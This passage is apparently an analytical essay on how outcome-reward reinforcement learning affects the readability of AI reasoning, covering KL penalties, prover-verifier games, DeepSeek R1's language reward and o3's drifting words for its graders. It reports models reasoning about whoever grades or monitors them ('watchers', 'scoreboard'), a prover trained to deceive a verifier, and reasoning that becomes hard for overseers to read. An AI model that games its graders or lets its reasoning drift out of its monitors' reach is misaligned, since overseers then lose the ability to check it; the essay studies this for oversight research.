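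This reasoning treats distance from the original model as harmless and leaves out readability. The published breakdown of which changes improved the score has no entry for removing the penalty, so we cannot tell whether removing it helped.

Developers have a practical reason to remove the penalty. The divergence adds up over the whole text, and DAPO allowed up to 20,480 tokens. A difference of 0.01 nats per token, sustained for 10,000 tokens, comes to 100 nats. With β at 0.01, the penalty is then 1, which equals the reward for a right answer when rewards are 1 or 0. The penalty applies equally to a better method of reasoning and to a strange choice of words, so a developer who wants better reasoning may have to allow strange wording.

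In theory, however, a model needs to move only a little from the original model to succeed every time. According to Dymetman's formulas, the nearest distribution that always succeeds is −log A nats away, where A is the original success rate. However long the text, that is 0.7 nats for a problem the original model solves half the time and 14 nats for one it solves once in a million attempts. The reward doesn't require any further movement, although a real network may be unable to improve its reasoning without changing much else.

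DAPO's Clip-Higher method also loosens clipping, letting a word's probability rise by 28 per cent, instead of the usual 20, before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Even ordinary clipping would not replace the KL penalty, because it limits how fast the language can change but not how far it can move from the original model's.

The researchers found that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words. They blamed the way GRPO averages over each attempt, which gives each word in a long attempt less weight, and changed the calculation so that all words count equally. This change penalizes gibberish in failed attempts more strongly, but it reinforces gibberish in successful ones just as strongly.

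*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) tests a compromise that weakens the penalty wherever the original model was unsure of the next word. This version beat the ordinary penalty on addition problems. It would probably protect grammar, where the original model is usually confident, but it would offer less protection for choices between near-synonyms, where neutral drift is most likely.

Recent papers differ on whether to use the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes it for problems with checkable answers but omits it from the main experiments on other problems. *BIRD-RL* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work with databases, keeps it.

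Developers may include the penalty but apply it incorrectly. Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible text, so developers estimate it from the texts the model has just written. The simplest estimate is log(π/π₀) for each word. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) list language drift among the problems the penalty is meant to reduce. Their paper, *A Comedy of Estimators*, shows that this estimate works when developers subtract it from the reward. If they instead add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises, its average push is zero, for the same reason that c − p averages zero in the two-word example. The penalty then adds noise without holding the language in place. When Shah and colleagues tried this on models with seven and eight billion parameters, training became unstable at several values of β.

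GRPO also puts the penalty in the loss, but estimates it differently. Shah and colleagues find that this estimate does not give the exact gradient either, although training stayed stable. In the two-word example, its average pull is η × β × (p₀ − p), where p₀ is the starting probability of "therefore". This is almost the same as the correct pull near the starting point, so GRPO's version should still restrain drift there.

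The penalty also depends on which model serves as the reference. BIRD-RL uses the model from the previous stage of training, and in one set of experiments *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far. When the reference is updated during reinforcement learning, the penalty no longer counts the drift that has already happened. With β at 0.1, the two-word model typically moves only 0.35 from its reference. But if each stage starts from the previous stage's model and uses it as the new reference, these movements accumulate. After 18 stages, the typical distance from the original model is 1.5, as far as the word drifted in 10,000 updates with no penalty.

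## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the rule that kept its reasoning in one language

In an experiment at OpenAI, a small KL penalty failed to keep a language model's solutions readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model wrote clearly at first because it had learned from human derivations. Its solutions then grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

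Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. Some of the errors may reflect the time limit, since even a clear solution takes longer to check if it solves the problem three ways.

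The extra length may well have increased the reward, because trying a second method can expose a mistake in the first. No one knows whether the unintelligible passages also helped.

### Training for a weaker reader

To restore readability, Kirchner and colleagues had the model (the "prover") write for a much weaker model (the "verifier"), which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had two steps.

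1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.

In the next round, a fresh copy of the verifier also learned from the earlier deceptions. The two models would have had trouble developing a private code for "this is correct", because the sneaky prover could have used it too.

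By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the original model, even though the training used no human judgments. But the prover kept only half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent without it.

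The tax may not support the strong claim, because the game trained the model to do more than write readably. The same weights were also trained to deceive, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. A correct solution also received a reward of −1 if the verifier rated it no more convincing than the average attempt. The results depended on the verifier's size too. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor, repetitive solutions. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

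Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model. A solver trained only for correctness got 57.0 per cent of test problems right. A second model, the translator, rewrote its solutions for a small verifier, and 56.9 per cent of the rewritten solutions were right. A single model trained in a version of the original game got only 22.3 per cent right. The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

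The solver has already found the answer when the translator begins, so the translation does not show whether clear English can support the reasoning itself. It also does not solve the problem for someone monitoring the solver. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even though it could describe a quite different route to that answer.

### Answers, tags and nothing else

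In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known example of training for outcomes at scale. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of first showing the model examples of good reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

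The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program checked, and to putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and GRPO compared their scores. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

Little in the training kept the model's language from drifting. DeepSeek used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, but the penalty's weight was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

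During training, the model came to use words associated with checking and doubt, such as "wait", "however" and "mistake", five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Part of this late rise may have occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200. "Wait" probably also became more common because it led the model to recheck its work, so its rise is not an example of neutral drift.

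DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reasoning suffered from "poor readability" and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. It attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. This fits the two-word example, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese may have a real chance of writing 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence but would almost never write "marrow" for "therefore".

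Mixing languages is a mild form of illegibility, since a reader who knows both may understand the text just as well. It also has the advantage that a program can count it.

### Readable examples and a reward for one language

DeepSeek took several measures to keep the reasoning of its second model, R1, readable. It first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, most of them based on R1-Zero's own correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, translating passages that mixed languages into the language of the question, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

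DeepSeek says it created the new examples mainly to make the product pleasant to use. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and the new examples used "I" because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

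If an English chain of thought has 1,000 words and 50 of them are Chinese, the language consistency reward is 0.95 instead of 1. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so mixing in that much Chinese would still increase the average total reward if it improved the success rate by more than five percentage points.

GRPO can greatly amplify this small difference because it divides by the spread of scores. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, but one contains a little Chinese and the rest are entirely in English. Only the Chinese makes their scores differ, so the mixed attempt gets the same downward push that a single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get without the language reward. On problems that the model always solves or always fails, training therefore acts mainly on the language reward.

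This probably made up for the weakness of the other restraints. R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used the same light KL penalty as R1-Zero, and its clipping was so loose that it hardly protected the model's existing habits. A word's probability could rise to eleven times its earlier value before clipping took effect, compared with the more usual limit of 1.2 times.

The reward counts words regardless of their meaning, so a chain of thought in which "marrow" stood for "therefore" would get the full reward, as would a random list of English words. Some language mixing also remained. When DeepSeek gathered solutions from the model after this stage, it found some "chaotic and difficult to read", and it discarded any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

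DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on about 600,000 of the remaining solutions and 200,000 examples of other kinds. This resembles seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues used in the translation game. Restarting from the base model discarded any drift in the old weights, so the new model could pick up the old one's odd habits only from text that had passed the filter. A second stage of reinforcement learning, again with the language reward, completed R1.

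The table shows the scores, in per cent, at these stages. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | After retraining the base model | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
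| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The model trained on readable examples was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the loss. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and programming but lower on the olympiad and the science questions. Too much changed between the two models to tell from these scores how much making the reasoning readable lowered performance.

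### Did mixing languages help?

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language as reinforcement learning continued without the reward, but consistency remained stable with it. Adding the reward left accuracy about the same on a mathematics test and slightly lower on a coding test.

The steady decline is one of the clearest observations of language drift in a reasoning model trained on outcomes. It does not show whether mixing languages earned more reward or was just not penalised. In the two-word example, the average share of the common word also falls through chance alone.

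The small loss in coding is the better evidence for the strong claim, because it suggests that mixed language earned slightly more reward. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. It traces the mixing of English and Chinese through the stages of model development and identifies RLVR as the main trigger. Models mixed languages more on harder questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they were significantly more accurate when free to use both languages than when restricted to one. The researchers also trained a small program, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal state whether a switch of language would help. Using the probe to guide switches gave better results than reasoning in one language. The researchers conclude that mixing is "a deliberate strategy".

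That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that has learned to reason in two languages is at a disadvantage when someone suddenly forbids one of them, because it has to continue with a less likely word each time it would have switched. The same model might have done just as well in one language if it had trained that way from the start. The probe's success is more persuasive evidence that some switches help. But there would be little need for a probe to choose among switches if every one helped, so some are probably useful and others neutral.

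The language reward may also have lowered the coding score by disturbing training. When all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, outcome reward alone produces no update. With the language reward added, GRPO makes a full-sized update unrelated to solving the problem. These updates could interfere with what the model has learned, even if mixing languages has no value.

Another possible cause is that program code consists largely of English keywords and symbols. If the formula counts these as foreign words in a Chinese chain of thought, it discourages the model from drafting code while it thinks. That would explain why performance fell in coding but not in mathematics.

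A fairer test would add a reward of the same size for some harmless trait, such as short paragraphs, and see whether the coding score fell by as much. DeepSeek tested one small model, which scored slightly lower on one of two tests, and that drop could also be chance. At most, the comparison shows that mixing languages helped this model very little. That is encouraging for developers, because they can keep a reward that lowers scores so little.

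Other developers have penalized language mixing quite differently. *R3S* (2026), a method for training models to reason in many languages, gives a correct answer full reward only if a language detector finds both the reasoning and the answer in the target language. The output must also be free of repetition and in the right format. A wrong answer that meets these conditions earns 0.1, while a correct answer in the wrong language earns nothing, so reasoning in another language is never worthwhile, even if it improves accuracy. *FEVO* (2025), a recipe for training financial models, is more lenient. It gives 2 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, and deducts half a point only if neither Chinese nor English passes a threshold. A mostly English chain of thought with some Chinese can therefore avoid the penalty.

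### Shorthand that saves nothing

DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, with a reward for consistent language and a penalty on length. Its reasoning can look like the beginning of a compressed private code. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined this reasoning using logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. V3.2 starts a puzzle in fairly complete sentences, but as it continues, it drops verbs and the spaces after commas, abbreviates names and occasionally uses a Chinese word.

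If the length penalty produced these abbreviations, they should use fewer tokens (the units in which models process text) than the full words. Most of the ones 1a3orn checked did not. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are all one token. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, but 89 when 1a3orn wrote out the shortened words in full.

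People abbreviate to save letters, but saving letters has no benefit for a language model. 1a3orn therefore concludes that V3.2 is imitating the hurried notes people write to themselves, which would have been in its pretraining data.

The Chinese words support the same conclusion. Some contain mistakes that a person might make when typing. In one chain of thought the model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, evidently in place of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A language model does not type, so it most likely learned the error from human text.

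On this account, training made the model more likely to use a style that people already use in their notes, as one would expect from a policy gradient. That is reassuring for a reader who has seen such notes before, but a person's notes can be unreadable to anyone else. A model that moved further in this direction could become very hard to follow without inventing a language.

The token counts also cover only part of the shorthand, because in the 89-token version 1a3orn restored the missing letters but not the missing words. Dropping "is" from a sentence saves a token, so the length penalty may well have encouraged dropping words. The abbreviations could then have come with the rest of the note-taking style, even though they saved no tokens.

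The sample is small and informal, drawn mainly from one model, one kind of puzzle and passages that 1a3orn selected. The counts show that these abbreviations were inefficient, but not how common such abbreviations are. V3.2 is also weak evidence of how outcome reward alone affects language, because its developers had also rewarded it for staying in one language.

1a3orn looked at hundreds of chains of thought from other open-weight models, including the Chinese models Ling and GLM. These too seemed to imitate human shorthand, and none looked like the start of a new language. There is a wider dispute over what reasoning looks like by default, which includes whether these chains of thought would have stayed so readable without language rewards or readable training examples.

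## OpenAI's o3 and words that changed meaning during training

1a3orn makes an exception for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The model sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble notes a person would write. A less obvious change came earlier in o3's training, when ordinary words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to mean whatever was grading or overseeing the model.

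### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved during training. By "metagaming" they mean reasoning about whatever grades or monitors a task, rather than about the task itself. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning for capabilities, before OpenAI had trained the model for safety or alignment. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

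The researchers gave the checkpoints five test scenarios, including an impossible coding task and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early checkpoints rarely used any of them. Later ones used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. For example, the model increasingly used "scoreboard" to mean the process that was scoring its own performance, rather than a scoreboard in the game.

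Unlike the translation agents that wrote "punk" for "child", o3 had learned English from an enormous body of text before its word meanings shifted.

Some of this shift may come from what the model wrote about rather than how it used words. Suppose that early in training the model mentions a scoreboard inside the story ten times and its grader ten times, calling the grader a "scoreboard" once. One in eleven uses of the word then refers to the grader. If mentions of the grader rise to 200 while mentions of the story's scoreboard stay at ten, and the model still calls the grader a "scoreboard" one time in ten, 20 of the 30 uses refer to the grader. The word's usual meaning has changed, although the model is no more likely than before to call its grader a "scoreboard" when it mentions it.

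The model wrote about grading more often as training went on. In one scenario, reasoning about grading increased steadily while the chains of thought stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's counts cover only four words, not every expression the model used for its grader, so they don't show how much of the shift came from a change of topic.

The model used "Redwood" more broadly, for almost anything to do with evaluation, deception or alignment. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation. Across the five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A LessWrong commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that the rate reached 0.35 uses per thousand tokens, or three or four in a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare uses across scenarios rather than across checkpoints, so the word may have had its broad meaning before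 this part of training.

### Why a changed meaning is harder to notice than gibberish

To find unusual vocabulary, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared how often each word appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. This works well for words like "overshadow", which appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning, according to a figure cited in the LessWrong discussion.

The researchers needed extensive manual review to find "watchers" and "scoreboard", which did not stand out in this way. An automatic check would pass a sentence such as "the watchers may check the file" because it is good English. A careful reader might wonder who the watchers are in a scenario about a spreadsheet, but if the scenario included security guards, the reader would assume they were the watchers and move on.

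The evaluation group METR noted that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes recognised a test correctly but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly any evaluation. If they are right, METR mistook the model's private term for a factual error, which shows that even experienced readers can misread such terms.

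Detecting the change also requires samples from earlier in training, because one chain of thought can't show that a word used to mean something else. A company that keeps its checkpoints could partly automate the search by taking 50 uses of each of 5,000 common words from each of two checkpoints and having another model label what each use refers to. That is half a million passages, which is a lot for people but manageable for a language model. The labelling model would have to avoid METR's possible mistake, though, and outsiders seldom have the checkpoints.

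### The repeated strings came later

Schoen, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, reports that the extreme repetitions in the released o3 do not appear after capability training alone. Schoen attributes them largely to the safety training that followed, in which OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning directly to the reasoning text. This surprised Schoen, who had not known it when first publishing on o3's odd language.

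If this is right, an intervention on the text made it less readable, and the strings are poor evidence of what outcome reward does to language. The commenter who suggested that o3's writing had changed because nothing kept it humanlike gave the "disclaim" string as the example. That suggestion may explain o3's vocabulary but not the repetition.

The odd vocabulary seems to predate the safety training. In excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from a late capability checkpoint, the model wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". It also wrote "Myself" where a person would write "I". The model didn't repeat the same word over and over in these passages, so safety training may have turned existing habits into loops.

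Supervised fine-tuning helps keep a model's language readable only if its examples resemble human writing, as the rewritten examples for DeepSeek's R1 did. OpenAI has not published the examples it used for o3. If they came from a model that already wrote "illusions" in strange places, imitating them would have taught o3 to do so more often. This is a guess, and Schoen's account relies on comparing samples from before and after safety training, without an experiment that isolates the cause.

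Few people think the repetitions help the model. One chain of thought contains the same 14-word phrase 14 times before the model gets out of the loop. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that if such text is useful at all, it is very inefficient, and says Schoen agrees that the loops probably have no function. As filler, the repetitions may harm legibility less than "watchers" does, though they look much worse.

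A participant in the discussion points out that the strange words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests for scheming. 1a3orn had guessed that researchers were showing perhaps the oddest one in a thousand examples. 1a3orn then accepted that the words were very common, but maintained that researchers had still selected the passages they published.

### GPT-5 and its successors

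OpenAI normally shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, so most evidence about later models comes from testers with special access. In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR found several instances of "non-standard language" similar to what it had seen in GPT-5, and limited evidence that such language was less frequent than in GPT-5.

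One sample of the model's reasoning is about whether to reuse existing programs written in Rust. It mentions that some might be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". Crates are Rust's software packages. "Code illusions" has no established meaning, and METR interprets it as a solution that might not be valid. The rest of the passage is clipped but easy to follow, as in "Good to skip compile to save time."

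OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify this, and the statement does not cover whether OpenAI trained the reasoning to be clearer in style. If it did, that training would explain the possible improvement in readability since GPT-5. Schoen suspects that OpenAI trained the later GPT-5 models this way, whose reasoning reads more like that of an ordinary assistant.

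There are fewer samples from GPT-5.2. A participant in the LessWrong discussion found two of its full chains of thought in a research paper. Neither contained o3's peculiar words, although the reasoning looked similar to o3's in other ways.

A later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, showed a different change. Its system card reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5 and 0.012 per cent for a variant of GPT-5.2. At these rates, a 10,000-token chain of thought would contain 55 such tokens on average, compared with one or two for the earlier models.

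Apollo reports that these words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. An average of 0.55 per cent could come from a few foreign words in every chain of thought, or from one chain in a hundred that was more than half foreign. Apollo says the model "often" included such words, which suggests that they were not limited to a few bad cases. The count also leaves out any Spanish or German, which use the Latin alphabet.

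English words that changed meaning during training are a much bigger problem than foreign words used in their usual sense, because nobody can look up how the model uses "Redwood".

The figures also show no steady decline in readability. The share of non-Latin tokens was slightly lower in the GPT-5.2 variant than in GPT-5, and then about 46 times as high in GPT-5.3-Codex. The models were trained differently, and GPT-5.3-Codex specialises in long programming tasks, so the jump could have many causes.

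OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a more recent model, reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning, meaning reasoning concealed in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. That is reassuring about secret codes, but it doesn't rule out semantic drift, which doesn't involve concealment. o3 was reasoning openly about oversight when it wrote "watchers", but readers didn't associate that word with oversight.

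### Useful terms or undirected drift

The new meanings might have spread because they helped the model. English has short words for particular kinds of oversight, such as "grader", "monitor" and "test", but no common word that covers all of them across training, testing and ordinary use. The model often moved between these ideas, and in one passage used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably. A vague word like "watchers" would let it reason about being checked without deciding who was checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also lacked a word they needed, and borrowed "metagaming" from tabletop games.

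However, the model also used "reward" more often as training went on, so the unusual terms did not replace the plain one. This counts against the idea that "scoreboard" had a large advantage over "reward". It also makes it unlikely that the model was avoiding words a monitor might look for. The model had not yet had any safety training that could have taught it to avoid them.

1a3orn regards a new sense of "watchers" as ordinary jargon, and remarks that bored nine-year-olds can invent stranger language in five minutes. Schoen replies that nobody is predicting an entirely new language. Schoen's concern is whether meanings drift by default, because even modest changes can make evidence of misbehaviour harder to find. Schoen's argument is stronger here, since a reader can lose track of an argument when only two or three of its words have changed meaning. But 1a3orn is right that such terms are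 far from a private language, and a glossary could probably make most of them readable.

The most direct test would be to replace "scoreboard" with "the process that grades my answer" partway through the reasoning and see whether accuracy falls. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report such a test. In a less direct test, Nostalgebraist found that models seemed confused by some of OpenAI's odd words when they appeared in a user's message. Schoen considers this test invalid because a model may treat words in its own reasoning differently from the same words in a message.

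Undirected drift explains the choice of words fairly well, since "scoreboard" is not an obviously better name than "grader". It explains their new meanings less well. If words had changed meaning purely by chance, "watchers" could have come to mean a file or a number, and there would be no reason for several words to end up referring to the grader.

The two explanations are compatible if training rewarded reasoning about grading, regardless of what the model called its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think such reasoning may be broadly useful for earning reward, and they found more of it in capability tests as well. Training would then make the model mention its grader more often, and the name it happened to use would become more frequent too, as another form of hitchhiking.

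Words for a topic would also drift faster if the topic came up more often. In the two-word example, each update includes one choice between "therefore" and "marrow". If the model made that choice 20 times per attempt, independently, the variance of each update would be 20 times as large, and chance would typically move the preference about four and a half times as far. Names for a heavily rewarded topic may therefore be less stable than names for things the model seldom mentions.

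Schoen and Nitishinskaya's checkpoints show that word usage changed during capability training, before any safety training could have affected it. The checkpoints come from a single run, so they can't show whether the model came to use these particular words by chance or because of reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw metagaming increase in more recent runs, but they don't report whether the same vocabulary developed. Several runs from the same starting model would show whether "scoreboard" emerges each time or the term varies between runs.

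The checkpoints also do not come from a clean test of outcome reward. OpenAI has not published the full reward for o3, and Schoen says all developers use some form of length penalty. Such a penalty could explain missing articles and verbs, but it would not explain why the model used "scoreboard" instead of "grader". Outsiders also can't calculate a rate of drift, because they don't know how many updates separate the checkpoints.

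### Inheritance from earlier reasoning

The third explanation applies mainly to the later models. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models largely on o3's chains of thought. This would have happened in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that 1a3orn thinks largely determines how a model writes out its reasoning. A model that learned from o3's reasoning would pick up the word "illusions" along with the useful parts, even if the word had never helped any model reason.

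OpenAI has not confirmed this. One participant in the discussion asks why the company would not have filtered out the strange passages first, and suggests that almost every o3 transcript contained some strangeness, so a perfectly clean set may have been impossible to assemble. The models may also resemble each other because o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all started from the same pretrained model.

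Inheriting language from an earlier model cannot explain why meanings changed between o3's own checkpoints, but it could make the results of drift last much longer. In the two-word example, a word that starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent hardly becomes more or less likely, because training rarely samples it. If one model nevertheless comes to use the word 10 per cent of the time, and its successor learns from its reasoning, the successor starts at 10 per cent. Each update then typically moves the preference more than nine times as far as it would at 0.1 per cent, so pretraining on human text protects the successor against drift much less than it protected the first model.

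If the GPT-5 models learned their style from o3, the "illusions" found in each of them belong to the same case of drift as o3's. 1a3orn counts the whole family as one case. The only other evidence of truly strange language that 1a3orn recognises is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found frequent illegibility in DeepSeek's models and in QwQ but much less in Claude.

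The non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex are harder to attribute to inheritance, because they were very rare in the two earlier models Apollo measured. They could have come from a new source of training data or from a change during reinforcement learning. Checkpoints from that model's training, like those from o3's, would show when the words became common.

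## Reasoning models whose text stayed readable

Most reasoning models write chains of thought that are much closer to ordinary English than o3's. nostalgebraist has read examples from about ten model families, including Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and finds this true of all of them. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had far more reinforcement learning. On one organic chemistry question, DeepSeek's R1 wrote remarks such as "Perhaps I misread the name", while o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted." If outcome reward makes language unreadable by default, something else must have kept these models readable.

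### Two explanations for the same models

In an exchange in 2026, Schoen argued that semantic drift happens by default, unless something in the training prevents it. Schoen's evidence included o3's checkpoints, the poor readability of R1-Zero and the unintelligible solutions that Kirchner and colleagues saw at OpenAI. Schoen also cited researchers at Meta, who found that gibberish usually received less reward and became rarer early in training. It could become more common later, especially in software engineering, when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

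On this view, the readable models stayed readable because of something in their training that outsiders didn't know about. Schoen suspects this most strongly of Claude. Nearly all developers penalize length in some way, which should produce clipped phrases such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining". Claude's reasoning has few such phrases, so Schoen infers that something in its training rewarded full, pleasant English.

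nostalgebraist and 1a3orn don't claim that models reason in polished English by default. nostalgebraist thinks that performance constrains the language only loosely, so it can go various ways depending on the training setup and the starting point. 1a3orn puts more weight on midtraining, which developers probably alternate with reinforcement learning several times, so that each new round of examples can reset the style. Both regard o3 as the exception. If a simple recipe and some indifference to legibility were enough to produce o3's language, nostalgebraist would expect another company to have produced it by now.

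Among large models, R1-Zero comes closest to a clean test of outcome reward, and the evidence on its readability is mixed. DeepSeek itself found the reasoning hard to read, but nostalgebraist recalls it as much more legible than o3's.

The published measurements don't settle how unreadable the reasoning was. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gave R1-Zero an average illegibility score of 4.59 and R1 a score of 4.30, with higher scores meaning harder to read. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable achieved very little. nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault instead. The study ran the models through a service that passes requests to many different hosts, and a badly configured host can make R1 produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup" in both its answers and its reasoning. Arun Jose, who ran the study, replied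 that the hosts with legible output had seemed to be the ones running a compressed version of the model. nostalgebraist then repeated the experiment with a different host and got much less illegibility and much higher accuracy. Changing the host can't undo the effects of training, so at least part of the original result came from the way the model was run.

### When graders saw the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that some of their graders, the language models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, accidentally had access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the error affected 8 per cent of Anthropic's reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that OpenAI's affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking.

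These are the kind of anchors Schoen had in mind, if the graders scored readable text higher. Nobody had told them to, but a language model judging an answer may well give it a slightly higher score when the reasoning beside it is clear.

The two-word example shows roughly how strong that preference would have to be. If each update averages over 100 attempts, a reward difference of 0.0017 moves the model's preference about as far over 10,000 updates as chance typically does. To produce that difference, graders who see the reasoning in 8 per cent of attempts would have to score "therefore" about 0.02 higher than "marrow" in those attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they see it in 1.5 per cent, the gap would have to be about 0.11. Anthropic's error could therefore have kept the language readable through a faint preference, while OpenAI's would have needed a fairly obvious one. Both gaps would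 be smaller in longer runs.

OpenAI looked for an effect and found none. Its graders gave much the same rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same score. Redwood Research's reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm. The comparison of graders could still have missed a disagreement in 1 per cent of cases, and the reviewer guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. Even a small fraction of a run that size can exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject.

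OpenAI's result suggests that accidentally showing graders the reasoning did little to keep it readable in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If seeing the reasoning barely changed the rewards, the graders were barely rewarding clarity. Claude's reasoning was exposed to graders more, and Claude also had older sources of readable text. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the reasoning in earlier models and stopped with Claude 4.5. The later models still learned from the earlier models' reasoning before their own reinforcement learning began.

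nostalgebraist takes this history as support for the importance of a good starting point, while Schoen guesses that every Claude model has in effect trained significantly on its reasoning. They are describing the same inheritance. The disclosures weaken Claude as an example of a model that stayed readable with nothing to keep it so, and Schoen is right about that. But they don't tell us that Claude would have drifted otherwise. If a readable start and a little accidental grading are enough to preserve English through a very large run, then drift is easy to prevent.

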